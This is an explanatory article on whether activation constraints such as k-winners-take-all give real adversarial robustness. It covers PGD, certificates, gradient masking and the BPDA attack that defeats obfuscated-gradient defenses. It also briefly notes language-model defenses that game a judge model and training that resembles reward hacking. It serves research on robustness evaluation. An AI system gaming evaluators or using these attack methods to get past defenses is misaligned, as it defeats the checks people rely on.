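# Do activation-level constraints give real guarantees or only the appearance of them?

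## Activations, adversarial examples and what counts as a guarantee

An activation-level constraint is a rule that limits the values a neural network's internal units may take. Some of these rules keep only the largest values in a layer and set the rest to zero. Others keep each value within a fixed range, or limit how fast the values can change as the input changes. Researchers have proposed them to make networks harder to fool, easier to understand or easier to control. The rule always holds because the network's arithmetic enforces it, but whether it provides the intended benefit varies greatly between constraints. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers have attacked and defended for more than a decade under precisely stated conditions.

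### Inside a classifier

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds an offset to each result and usually passes the results through a simple function. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations, one for each unit. A common choice of function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for proving networks robust, write the step from one layer to the next as

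ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, then zᵢ₊₁ = ReLU(ẑᵢ₊₁),

where z₁ is the input, W holds the weights and b the offsets. ReLU is already a mild activation constraint: whatever the input, no unit that uses it can output a negative number.

The last layer skips the ReLU and produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. A loss function compares the logits with the correct answer and returns a single number, which is small when the correct class's logit is well above the others and large when another class's logit is higher. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same calculation can be done for the input. For an image, it tells an attacker which direction to nudge each pixel to increase the loss.

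### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.8) scores 0.2, so the classifier answers "yes"; assume this is correct. An attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.1. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ both reduce the score, so the attacker changes the input to (0.4, 0.9), which scores −0.1, and the answer becomes "no". The score has dropped by 0.3, the most the limit allows, since the maximum drop is the limit times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.1 × (2 + 1).

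Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the same arithmetic accounts for the weakness of much larger models. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, a change of ε per input can shift the score by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than ε, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks behave close enough to linearly over short distances that the same attack works on them.

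Random changes are far less harmful. In the two-coordinate example, only one sixteenth of the allowed square around (0.5, 0.8) scores below zero. Someone who tested the other three corners, (0.6, 0.9), (0.4, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.7), would get "yes" every time and might conclude that the classifier was safe.

Claims about robustness therefore need a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker may change and by how much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can show the defense to be wrong. The usual limit for images is the L-infinity limit ε, which caps the change to each value but lets all of them change at once. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, ε is normally 8/255, so each colour value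 may change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

Attacks differ mainly in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. Estimating gradients from queries alone is slow. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) count 120,001 queries for a single estimate on a 200-by-200 colour image. A transfer attack needs fewer queries, because the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. This often works, since separately trained models tend to share mistakes. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, as cryptographers do with their algorithms.

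The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Its update rule, in the notation of Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, is

δ ← P(δ + α · sign(∇L)).

Here δ is the change so far, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and α is the step size. Each round moves every coordinate by α in the direction that raises the loss, and P moves any coordinate that has gone past ε back to the limit. With α = 0.04, PGD takes the example input from (0.5, 0.8) to (0.46, 0.84), which scores 0.08, and then to (0.42, 0.88), which scores −0.04, so the attack succeeds in two steps. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD typically fools an undefended image classifier in three steps, though some images on defended models take thousands.

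PGD also supplies the best-known defense. Adversarial training runs an attack on the training images as training proceeds, and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimize over the weights θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

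where y is the correct label. PGD approximates the inner maximum and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under attack. The best figure that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists for the usual 8/255 limit is 75.28%, from a network that gets 93.6% of unaltered images right. The protection costs ordinary accuracy. Across 96 CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel measured an average loss of 7.59 percentage points against conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

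An L-infinity limit is a crude stand-in for "a change that should not matter". Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is invisible to people but can still exceed the limit. The limit is at least exact, and language models have no agreed equivalent. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a user may type anything and that "harmful output" has no formal definition, so it is hard to define what the attacker may do or what counts as success. They regard even the small-change problem for images as largely unsolved.

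### Ceilings and floors

A guarantee here is a statement about every input the threat model allows, not just nearly every one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

A classifier's margin against a rival class is the correct class's logit minus the rival's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that a network classifies all the allowed inputs correctly if the smallest value of every such margin over those inputs is above zero. A proof that this holds for a given input is a certificate. The two-coordinate classifier has a certificate at a smaller limit, ε = 0.05, because the score can drop by at most 0.15, so it never falls below 0.05 and the answer stays "yes". A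 certificate exists for any ε below 0.2/3, or about 0.067.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly both unchanged and under every allowed change. It normally can't be computed exactly for a deep network, because finding the worst allowed input is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, and known exact methods become impractical as networks grow. Researchers can instead compute upper and lower bounds on it.

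Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack then finds adversarial examples for 300 of the 900, and a proof method certifies 350 of the others. The attack shows that the true robust accuracy is at most 60%, because 300 images failed in addition to the 100 that were already misclassified, and the proofs show that it is at least 35%. The remaining 250 images are undecided, because the attack may have been too weak or the proof method too loose.

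Comparing the two bounds can also reveal mistakes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks. Accuracy under attack is higher at every limit tested. If it were lower at any of them, there would be a mistake in the proof or the code. Papers on training methods often state the same relation in terms of loss, which reverses the direction of the bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes adversarial training as minimizing a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since an attack may miss the worst input, and certified training as minimizing an upper bound.

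A failed attack changes neither the upper nor the lower bound on a model's robustness. Running PGD for longer can't always fix this. Doldo and colleagues show that, with a fixed step size, PGD often ends up cycling through the same few points forever. Once that happens, the run will find nothing, but an adversarial example may still exist elsewhere in the allowed region.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) measured how far the true worst-case loss can exceed the loss that a particular attack causes, a gap they call obscurity. One published defense kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, under the attack they used to reproduce its original evaluation, but 0% under their stronger attack. Another fell from 75% to under 10% on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network did not collapse this way,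 although it started much lower, at 47%.

Even a sound certificate covers only one input and its neighborhood, so a certified accuracy of 35% describes the test images and proves nothing about a new photograph. Carlini and colleagues count this as a key difference from proofs in cryptography. A certificate for ε = 8/255 also doesn't rule out failures at 9/255.

### The constraint, the intended property and the claim that links them

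Any argument for an activation constraint has three parts. The constraint is the rule on activations, which holds by construction. The intended property is what people want from the constraint, such as robustness, interpretability or safe behavior. The linking claim is that a network that satisfies the constraint also has the property.

A model can easily satisfy a constraint without having the property we want. If we clip the two-coordinate classifier's score to the range from −1 to 1, the score will stay in that range for every input, and we could truthfully call this a mathematical guarantee on the model's output. But the classifier still scores the input (0.4, 0.9) at −0.1 and misclassifies it.

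Whether an activation constraint gives a guarantee therefore depends on the linking claim, which can be a theorem, an experimental regularity or a hope. For the two-coordinate classifier, it is a theorem that changing each coordinate by at most ε moves the score by at most 3ε, so any score above 3ε is safe. The record CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list relies on an experimental regularity. It uses a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), by Amini and colleagues, that resets activations close to their average to that average. They also wrote an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around the particular defense under test, and ran it on a smaller network. The attack did more damage than plain PGD, but the network with the constraint still clearly outperformed the same network without it. This is decent evidence for the link, but because it comes from attacks, 75.28% is still only an upper bound on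 the record model's robust accuracy.

A linking claim can also change category. Experiments supported k-winners-take-all, a rule that keeps the k largest activations in a layer and zeroes the rest, until a better attack overturned that evidence.

When a constraint is only weakly linked to the property it is meant to guarantee, the link tends to fail because something is searching for cases where the constraint holds and the property does not. An attacker at test time does this deliberately. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen defenses they examined from leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all of these defenses had already faced some adaptive attack from their own inventors. The new attacks required no new techniques, only a more careful fit to each defense.

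Even with no attacker present, training can lower the measured loss without producing the intended property. Goodfellow and colleagues found this when they trained networks against small disturbances to the hidden activations instead of the input. Where nothing bounded the activations, they grew so large that a disturbance of fixed size became negligible. Something similar happens to networks trained only against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that changes every input value by ε at once. In the results Mucsányi and colleagues review, these networks resist that attack very well but fail completely against PGD.

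The last way to exploit a weak link is to choose a favorable evaluation, which researchers can do without bad faith. They decide which attack to run, for how many steps and against which substitute model, and they can easily stop once the results look good. Uesato and colleagues describe a model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack even though its true robust accuracy was 0%. Tramèr and colleagues found that inventors of defenses often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Language models create more opportunities for this because researchers commonly use a second model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that a defense whose output filter resembles that judge can earn a near-perfect score and still let through harmful answers that the judge misses.

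## How k-winners-take-all works and why its authors expected robustness

k-winners-take-all, or k-WTA, takes the place of ReLU in a network and lets only the k largest values in each layer through. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed it as a defense against attacks that follow gradients, and left every other part of the network alone. They presented the work in 2020 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, under the title *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. The change costs almost nothing to run, and it raised accuracy under white-box attack on every type of network they tried.

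### The activation function

Write y for the list of N numbers that a layer computes before it applies its activation function. k-WTA turns the list into

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

If several entries tie for kth place, those that come first in the list are kept. Layers differ in size, so the same k would keep a larger share of entries in a small layer than in a large one. Xiao and colleagues choose a sparsity ratio γ between 0 and 1 and set k = ⌊γN⌋ (γN rounded down) for a layer with N entries. They use one γ for the whole network because varying it from layer to layer brought no clear gain.

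Image classifiers mostly consist of convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters and produce one grid of numbers per filter. k-WTA could pick winners within each grid separately, but it worked best when the researchers picked them across all the grids at once. A layer with 64 grids of 32 by 32 produces 65,536 numbers, and at γ = 0.1 only 6,553 of them survive. Whether a unit survives depends on every other unit in the layer, including units that respond to the opposite corner of the picture, whereas with ReLU it depends only on the unit's own value. Finding the winners requires sorting, which is slower than ReLU, but the extra time is negligible compared with the matrix multiplications.

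By the 1980s, neural network researchers had designed circuits that pick out the largest of several numbers, and *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network* (Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, 1988) extended them to the K largest. The units in this network inhibit one another until the K that started highest settle at positive values and the rest at negative ones. If four units start at (0.3, −0.4, 0.7, 0.1) and K = 2, the first and third end up positive. The network's output shows which entries were largest but not their sizes, whereas k-WTA keeps their values so that later layers can compute with them.

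### A small change and a large jump

Suppose a layer has two units and k = 1. The values (1.00, 0.99) become (1.00, 0). If the first value falls by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.01, the values (0.99, 1.00) become (0, 1.00). The inputs have hardly changed, but a different unit is now active.

The next layer multiplies these numbers by its weights. If the weights are 2 and 5, its result goes from 2.00 to 5.00. With ReLU both units would stay active throughout, and the result would go from 6.95 to 6.98. Nearly all of the k-WTA change happens at the instant when the two values cross, at 0.995, where the result leaps by (5 − 2) × 0.995 = 2.985. In general, when unit j displaces unit i at a shared value x*, the jump is

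(Wⱼ − Wᵢ)x*,

where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the weights that the next layer applies to the two units. Shrinking the change to the input does not shrink the jump. Going from (0.9951, 0.9949) to (0.9949, 0.9951) produces the same leap of 2.985. This is what it means for a function to be discontinuous.

An attacker who can change the two values directly might start at (1.00, 0.99) and try to lower the result. The gradient there is (2, 0), so lowering the first value lowers the result by twice as much, and changing the second has no effect. Lowering the first value by 0.02 should therefore bring the result down to 1.96. But at (0.98, 0.99) the second unit replaces the first as the winner, and the result is 4.95. The gradient was correct at the starting point, but a step of 0.02 raised the result instead of lowering it.

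As long as the same units stay active in every layer, a k-WTA network is a linear function of its input and has a well-defined gradient. The gradient is undefined only at the boundaries where the set of active units changes. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, but they are continuous across these boundaries, whereas k-WTA networks jump. The defense therefore depends on how small the linear pieces are. If the nearest boundary is always closer than the attacker's step size, each step leaves the piece that the gradient describes.

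Xiao and colleagues checked this on trained networks by measuring the loss at 2,500 points around a CIFAR-10 test image, moving up to 0.04 each way along the gradient and along a random direction. The ReLU networks had a smooth loss surface that an attacker could climb, while the k-WTA surface was jagged, with spikes that grew more pronounced as γ fell.

### Dense discontinuities

Theorem 1 in the proposal concerns how closely the edges are packed around an input. It covers a single layer with m inputs and l outputs, where γ is below 0.48. The weights W are drawn independently from a bell curve and the offsets are zero, roughly as they would be before training.

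Multiplying an input x by a positive number scales all l values alike, so the winners stay the same. What matters is how far a second input x′ strays sideways from the direction of x. Let d be that sideways distance, measured after rescaling x′ to remove any difference along x itself, and let ‖x‖ be the length of x. If

l ≥ C · (m/(γβ)) · log(m/(γβ))

for a large enough constant C, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ every x′ with d²/‖x‖² ≥ β has a different set of winners from x. For β = 0.0001, this means every x′ that strays sideways by at least 1% of the length of x. The formal version adds a condition on the size of the weights, which random draws meet at least 99% of the time.

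The reason is that a wide layer has many units just above the cutoff and many just below it. A sideways move shifts each of them by a random amount, so at least one unit that was just above the cutoff will very probably fall below one that was just under it. The chance that no such swap happens shrinks exponentially as the layer gets wider.

That argument covers one x′, but the theorem covers all of them at once. The proof spreads a fine net of points over all the directions at a given angle from x and adds up the chances of failure. The width condition keeps the total tiny. The result extends to wider angles because the inputs that share a set of winners form a convex region. If an x′ at a wider angle had the same winners as x, so would every point on the straight line between them, including a point at the given angle, where the proof has already ruled this out.

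The width condition is hard to meet. For a CIFAR-10 image, m is 3,072. If a typical pixel value is 0.5 and an attacker moves every value by 0.031, then d²/‖x‖² is at most about 0.004. At γ = 0.1, the theorem requires a layer of more than 100 million units, even if C is only 1. The convolutional layer described above has 65,536. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so much narrower layers may also have densely packed edges, and the jagged loss surfaces suggest that they do. But the theorem doesn't cover the networks people actually train, both because they are too narrow and because it assumes untrained weights. The evidence for those networks comes from the loss-surface measurements.

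Theorem 1 shows only that the set of active units changes, which may or may not change the label. In the two-unit example, the swap changes the winner and raises the next layer's result from 2.00 to 5.00. If the network answers "yes" whenever that result is above 1, the answer is "yes" before and after the swap, but with a threshold of 3 the answer would flip. The theorem holds in both cases. Any useful classifier must give the same label to many sets of winners, because two photographs of cats will hardly ever activate the same 6,553 units. To get from changed winners to robustness, Xiao and colleagues need the further claim that an attacker who keeps crossing these edges will fail to find the inputs that the network gets wrong.

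### Why the network still trains

The jumps don't ruin training, even though it also follows gradients, taken with respect to the weights instead of the input. Theorem 2 partly explains why. Suppose no two of N training inputs point in the same direction. If a layer with random weights is wide enough, then with high probability no unit is a winner for more than one of them. Training can then adjust the next layer's weights for one input without affecting the others.

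A companion theorem shows that when the groups are separate, the next layer's weights can be chosen to reproduce any set of target outputs exactly. One way is to pick one winning unit for each input, set that unit's weight to the target output divided by the unit's value, and set every other weight to zero. The network can therefore memorize its training data, but the theorem doesn't show that it will do well on new images.

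The formal version of Theorem 2 holds k fixed while the layer grows, so the share of active units shrinks towards zero. At a fixed γ of 0.1, each input activates a tenth of the layer, so only about ten inputs can have completely separate groups of active units, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Xiao and colleagues accept that in practice the groups overlap and are only weakly correlated. Their explanation for real networks relies more on averaging. Training minimizes a loss summed over many images, and a small update to the weights changes the winners for only a few of them, so the jumps in individual images' losses almost disappear in the sum. They plotted the loss of a k-WTA network against changes in its weights during training, and the curve was largely smooth. A gradient attack works on one image with the weights fixed, so the jumps in that image's loss are not averaged out.

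A small γ slows training because each image then trains only a small part of the network, and different images train different parts. To reach a γ below 0.2, Xiao and colleagues therefore start higher and lower it gradually. For the main CIFAR-10 experiments without adversarial training, they made 50 passes through the training data at γ = 0.2, then lowered γ by 0.005 every two passes until it reached 0.1 after 40 more. Networks trained this way did better on both unaltered and attacked images than networks trained at the small γ from the start. With adversarial training, they skipped the schedule and trained k-WTA networks exactly as they trained ReLU networks.

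### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison uses ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and an L-infinity limit of 0.031 (about 8/255) on a scale from 0 to 1. Xiao and colleagues attacked each network with 40 steps of PGD, a variant of PGD with momentum, and two methods that look for the smallest change that causes an error, C&W and DeepFool. The robust accuracy they report is the network's accuracy under whichever of these attacks lowered it most.

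| Training | Activation | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 91.7% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |

At γ = 0.1, k-WTA lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.6 percentage points without adversarial training and 4.6 points with it, while raising accuracy under attack by 13.1 and 7.1 points respectively. The pattern held on larger networks, where k-WTA with adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 46.3% to 52.4% for DenseNet-121 and from 43.1% to 50.4% for a Wide ResNet. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits where the limit is much looser at 0.3, an ordinarily trained k-WTA network kept 62.2% accuracy under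 PGD, while its ReLU counterpart fell to zero. The k-WTA network's accuracy on unaltered digits was only a tenth of a point lower.

Discontinuity seems to help robustness only when the whole layer competes. Local winner-take-all, an older activation function that splits a layer into small groups and picks winners within each, is also discontinuous. At the same sparsity of 0.1, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 that used it had 3.7% accuracy under attack and 82.8% on unaltered images, both lower than with k-WTA.

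For smaller changes, k-WTA came close to matching adversarial training, which Xiao and colleagues say is 10 to 20 times slower than ordinary training. In a separate set of PGD tests with changes limited to 1/255, an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet with ReLU kept 10.1% accuracy, the same network with k-WTA kept 74.6%, and an adversarially trained ReLU network kept 80.0%. At a limit of 8/255, accuracy fell to 22.5% for the k-WTA network and 43.1% for the adversarially trained ReLU network.

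Even on these figures, gradients remained useful to an attacker. At the usual limit, attacks reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained k-WTA ResNet-18 from 89.3% to 13.1%, so they succeeded on about 85% of the images it had classified correctly. k-WTA weakened some attacks far more than others. In another test, DeepFool, which treats the network as nearly linear around each image, reduced a ReLU ResNet-18 to 1.0% accuracy but reduced a k-WTA version with γ = 0.08 only from 86.1% to 83.5%. The momentum attack reduced the same k-WTA network to 32.1%.

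The effect of γ fits the theory reasonably well. As γ fell towards 0.1, ordinary accuracy barely changed and accuracy under attack rose. Below about 0.1, both dropped sharply. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. A smaller γ means fewer winners, which raises the value at which units swap places, and the jumps grow in proportion to that value. But the width condition in Theorem 1 has γ in the denominator, so in a layer of fixed size a smaller γ also puts the edges further apart, which gives the attacker more room in which the gradient is valid. The lower ordinary accuracy of very sparse networks must also account for some of the drop.

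k-WTA also held up better against transfer attacks. Among ordinarily trained networks, adversarial examples built on a ReLU ResNet-18 left a ReLU target of the same design with 5.9% accuracy and a k-WTA version with γ = 0.08 with 50.1%. In another set of tests, at γ = 0.1, Xiao and colleagues tried each kind of network as the substitute for the other. Examples built on a ReLU network left the k-WTA network with 61.2%, and examples built on a second k-WTA network, trained separately, left it with 71.2%. They concluded that the two kinds of network have largely separate adversarial examples.

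In the same tests, examples built on a k-WTA network left an undefended ReLU network with 75.5% accuracy, while examples from another ReLU network cut it to 4.8%. Undefended networks are easy to fool, so the k-WTA network must have been a poor source of attacks. That makes the 71.2% hard to interpret, because weak adversarial examples would leave almost any target with high accuracy. The 61.2% is better evidence, because examples from a ReLU substitute were effective against another network.

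### The case for robustness

Xiao and colleagues did not expect to get rid of adversarial examples. They cite studies which found that a network trained for high accuracy will always have some, and they propose instead to make them "evasive rather than eliminated". This is a different goal from robust accuracy in the strict sense, which counts an adversarial example as a failure however hard it is to find. A network that hid its adversarial examples perfectly could have a true robust accuracy of 0% and still withstand every attack that anyone tried. Whether it was worth using would depend on what attackers could do, and the argument for k-WTA is mostly about attackers. It has four premises:

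1. The strongest attacks find adversarial examples by following gradients.
2. In a k-WTA network almost any small step crosses an edge where the gradient is undefined, so the gradient is a poor guide.
3. No smooth function imitates a k-WTA network well enough to supply a substitute gradient.
4. Attacks that do without gradients are weaker.

If all four are true, an attacker will seldom find the adversarial examples that exist.

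Treating gradient attacks as the main threat was reasonable in 2019. PGD and similar attacks reduced ordinary networks to 0% accuracy, and even the most successful defense, adversarial training, relied on them. Theorem 1 supports the claim that edges make gradients useless to an attacker in the idealized case, and the jagged loss surfaces support it in practice, but gradients are still of some use to an attack that succeeds on 85% of images.

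The claim about smooth substitutes answers the objection that attackers had recovered usable gradients from earlier defenses that also hid them, by coarsening the input or adding randomness. A common method was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real network forwards but replaces the component that hides the gradient with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For example, if a defense rounds each pixel to one of a few levels, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the pixel were unchanged, because the rounded value is always close to the original.

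Xiao and colleagues argue that finding a good smooth approximation of k-WTA is "extremely hard, if not impossible", though they offer no proof. A slight change to the winners in an early layer can reorganize the winners in every later layer, so an approximation that is slightly wrong there may be entirely wrong by the last layer. Tramèr and colleagues later left finding a good approximation as an exercise for their readers.

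Xiao and colleagues base their claim that gradient-free attacks are weak on experience with other networks and on a few tests. In one test, 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each test image did not lower the accuracy of a k-WTA ResNet-18 with γ = 0.08. Another test used Boundary Attack++, which needs only the network's final answer. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ReLU network to 19.7% but left the k-WTA network at 66.2%, whereas PGD had reduced the same k-WTA network to 17.7%. Of the two adversarially trained networks, ReLU was more accurate under Boundary Attack++, at 73.3% compared with 67.7% for k-WTA. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gap to the k-WTA network's lower accuracy on unaltered images.

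Those tests allowed Boundary Attack++ at most 1,000 queries per image because it runs slowly. Estimating a single gradient on a CIFAR-10 image by changing one input at a time would take 3,073. The attack might have been strong with more queries. That matters less on an ordinary network, where an attacker with full access would simply use the gradient, but on a network designed to make the gradient useless, an attack that doesn't need it could easily be the stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues identified the proposal's unstated assumption as the belief that gradient attacks are always stronger, and they began there in the work that broke the defense.

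## Gradient masking and how it differs from robustness

A gradient attack can fail because the network is robust, meaning that no allowed change to the input causes an error. It can also fail because adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them, which is called gradient masking. The argument for k-WTA relies on masking, since k-WTA is designed to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than to remove them.

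Robust and masked networks differ in M, the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. Let A be the loss that a gradient attack reaches. In a robust network M is low, so A must be low too. In a masked network A is low but M is high. A gradient attack measures only A, so it can't distinguish the two networks.

### The rounded classifier

The two-coordinate classifier computes 2x₁ − x₂ and outputs "yes" when the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.8) scores 0.2, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1. If we round the score to the nearest 0.01, it becomes a step function, so its gradient is (0, 0) at almost every input. PGD moves each coordinate according to the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack never leaves (0.5, 0.8). An evaluation that used only PGD would count the input as safe.

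But (0.4, 0.9) still scores −0.1 and gets the answer "no". Rounding never turns a score of zero or less into a positive one, so every change that made the original classifier wrongly answer "no" does the same to the rounded one.

The attacker can recover the slope by measuring it over a longer distance. Raising x₁ by 0.05 lifts the score from 0.20 to 0.30, a slope of 2. Raising x₂ by 0.05 lowers it to 0.15, a slope of −1. Three evaluations of the classifier therefore give the gradient of the unrounded score, (2, −1). The step must be large enough to change the rounded score. Raising x₁ by only 0.001 gives 0.202, which rounds back to 0.20. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defense for image classifiers, compares gradients with measured slopes in this way, using steps from 0.01 down to 0.0001. On the rounded classifier, the smallest of those steps would usually show a slope of zero, which agrees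 with the useless gradient.

### Where the term comes from

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used "gradient masking" for techniques that produce a model without useful gradients, such as replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training examples. They got around masking by sending inputs to the target model, training an ordinary model as a substitute to imitate its answers, and computing gradients on the substitute. Defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened outputs of another, stopped the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) when they applied it directly to the defended model, but not when they applied it to a substitute and used the resulting inputs against the defended model.

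They also trained handwritten-digit classifiers on FGSM examples. When they trained with changes of 0.15 and attacked with changes of 0.3, the direct attack succeeded 10.12% of the time and the attack built on a substitute model succeeded 38.54% of the time. When they trained and attacked at 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. They concluded that training against very small changes had only masked the gradient, while training against larger ones had blocked the attack. But they tested only one-step attacks, and networks trained on FGSM usually fail against PGD, a multi-step attack.

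In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that training alone can cause gradient masking, without any component that breaks the gradient. They tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that had been trained on examples from a one-step attack. It misclassified 22.0% of unaltered photographs, and the one-step attack raised this only to 26.6%. Examples built on a different network, Inception v4, raised it to 36.3%, although an attacker with full access to a model should never do worse than one without. When they used half of the allowed change for a random step before computing the gradient, the error rate reached 64.8%.

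Training had bent the loss surface sharply around each photograph, so the gradient there pointed in a poor direction for an attack. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system achieves its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend. The network learned to make the attack produce weak adversarial examples instead of learning to resist strong ones. Its gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 in an ordinarily trained Inception v3, so they had not shrunk.

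In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defense's design. They examined nine ICLR 2018 papers that reported white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within each paper's own threat model. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce their robustness below what the original papers had reported.

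### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues sorted obfuscated gradients by cause. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the network contains a step with no useful derivative, as the rounded classifier does, or because the computation is numerically unstable. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes an accidental case in networks that read marks on voting ballots. Some of these networks gave one answer a probability of exactly 1, and limited numerical precision left the attack with a gradient of zero. A modified loss function solved the problem.

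Stochastic gradients come from networks that behave randomly. Suppose the two-coordinate classifier either adds 3x₁ to its score or subtracts 3x₁ on each run, with equal probability, and classifies by its average score over many runs. The average score is still 2x₁ − x₂, but the gradient of a single run is either (5, −1) or (−1, −1). The attacker needs to lower x₁, but half the time following the single-run gradient would raise it.

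Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. The gradient of a chain of steps is the product of the gradients of the individual steps. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks to about 0.0000000002 of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows to about 80 million times its original size. This affects defenses that clean an image with a long iterative procedure before classifying it, such as Defense-GAN, which searches for the closest image that a trained generator can produce and classifies that image.

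Athalye and colleagues avoided the long search by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's outputs, so they had to differentiate through the generator only once. They always found one, and the changes were only 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended digit classifier. These examples would have defeated Defense-GAN if its search were perfect. The actual search is imperfect and moved them to other images, which happened to make the attack fail. A different attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%, so it was the defense they only partly defeated.

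### A smooth stand-in on the backward pass

The standard way for an attacker to get around shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network on the forward pass and replaces the operation that breaks the gradient with a smooth approximation only on the backward pass. The attacker repeats both passes for every PGD step.

Rounding changes the classifier's score by at most 0.005, so the unrounded score is an obvious stand-in for computing the gradient. The gradient is then (2, −1) again, and PGD flips the rounded classifier's answer in two steps, as it did without the rounding.

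On real networks the approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than PGD would on a smooth network. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack became many times less effective on one defense and failed completely on another.

They used BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defense designed to make networks less linear (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018, *Thermometer Encoding*). The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each threshold the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so small changes to a pixel usually leave its code the same. Buckman and colleagues wrote a special attack for these codes and trained their network against it. They reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10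 under the strongest white-box attack they knew, up from a previous best of 50.00%.

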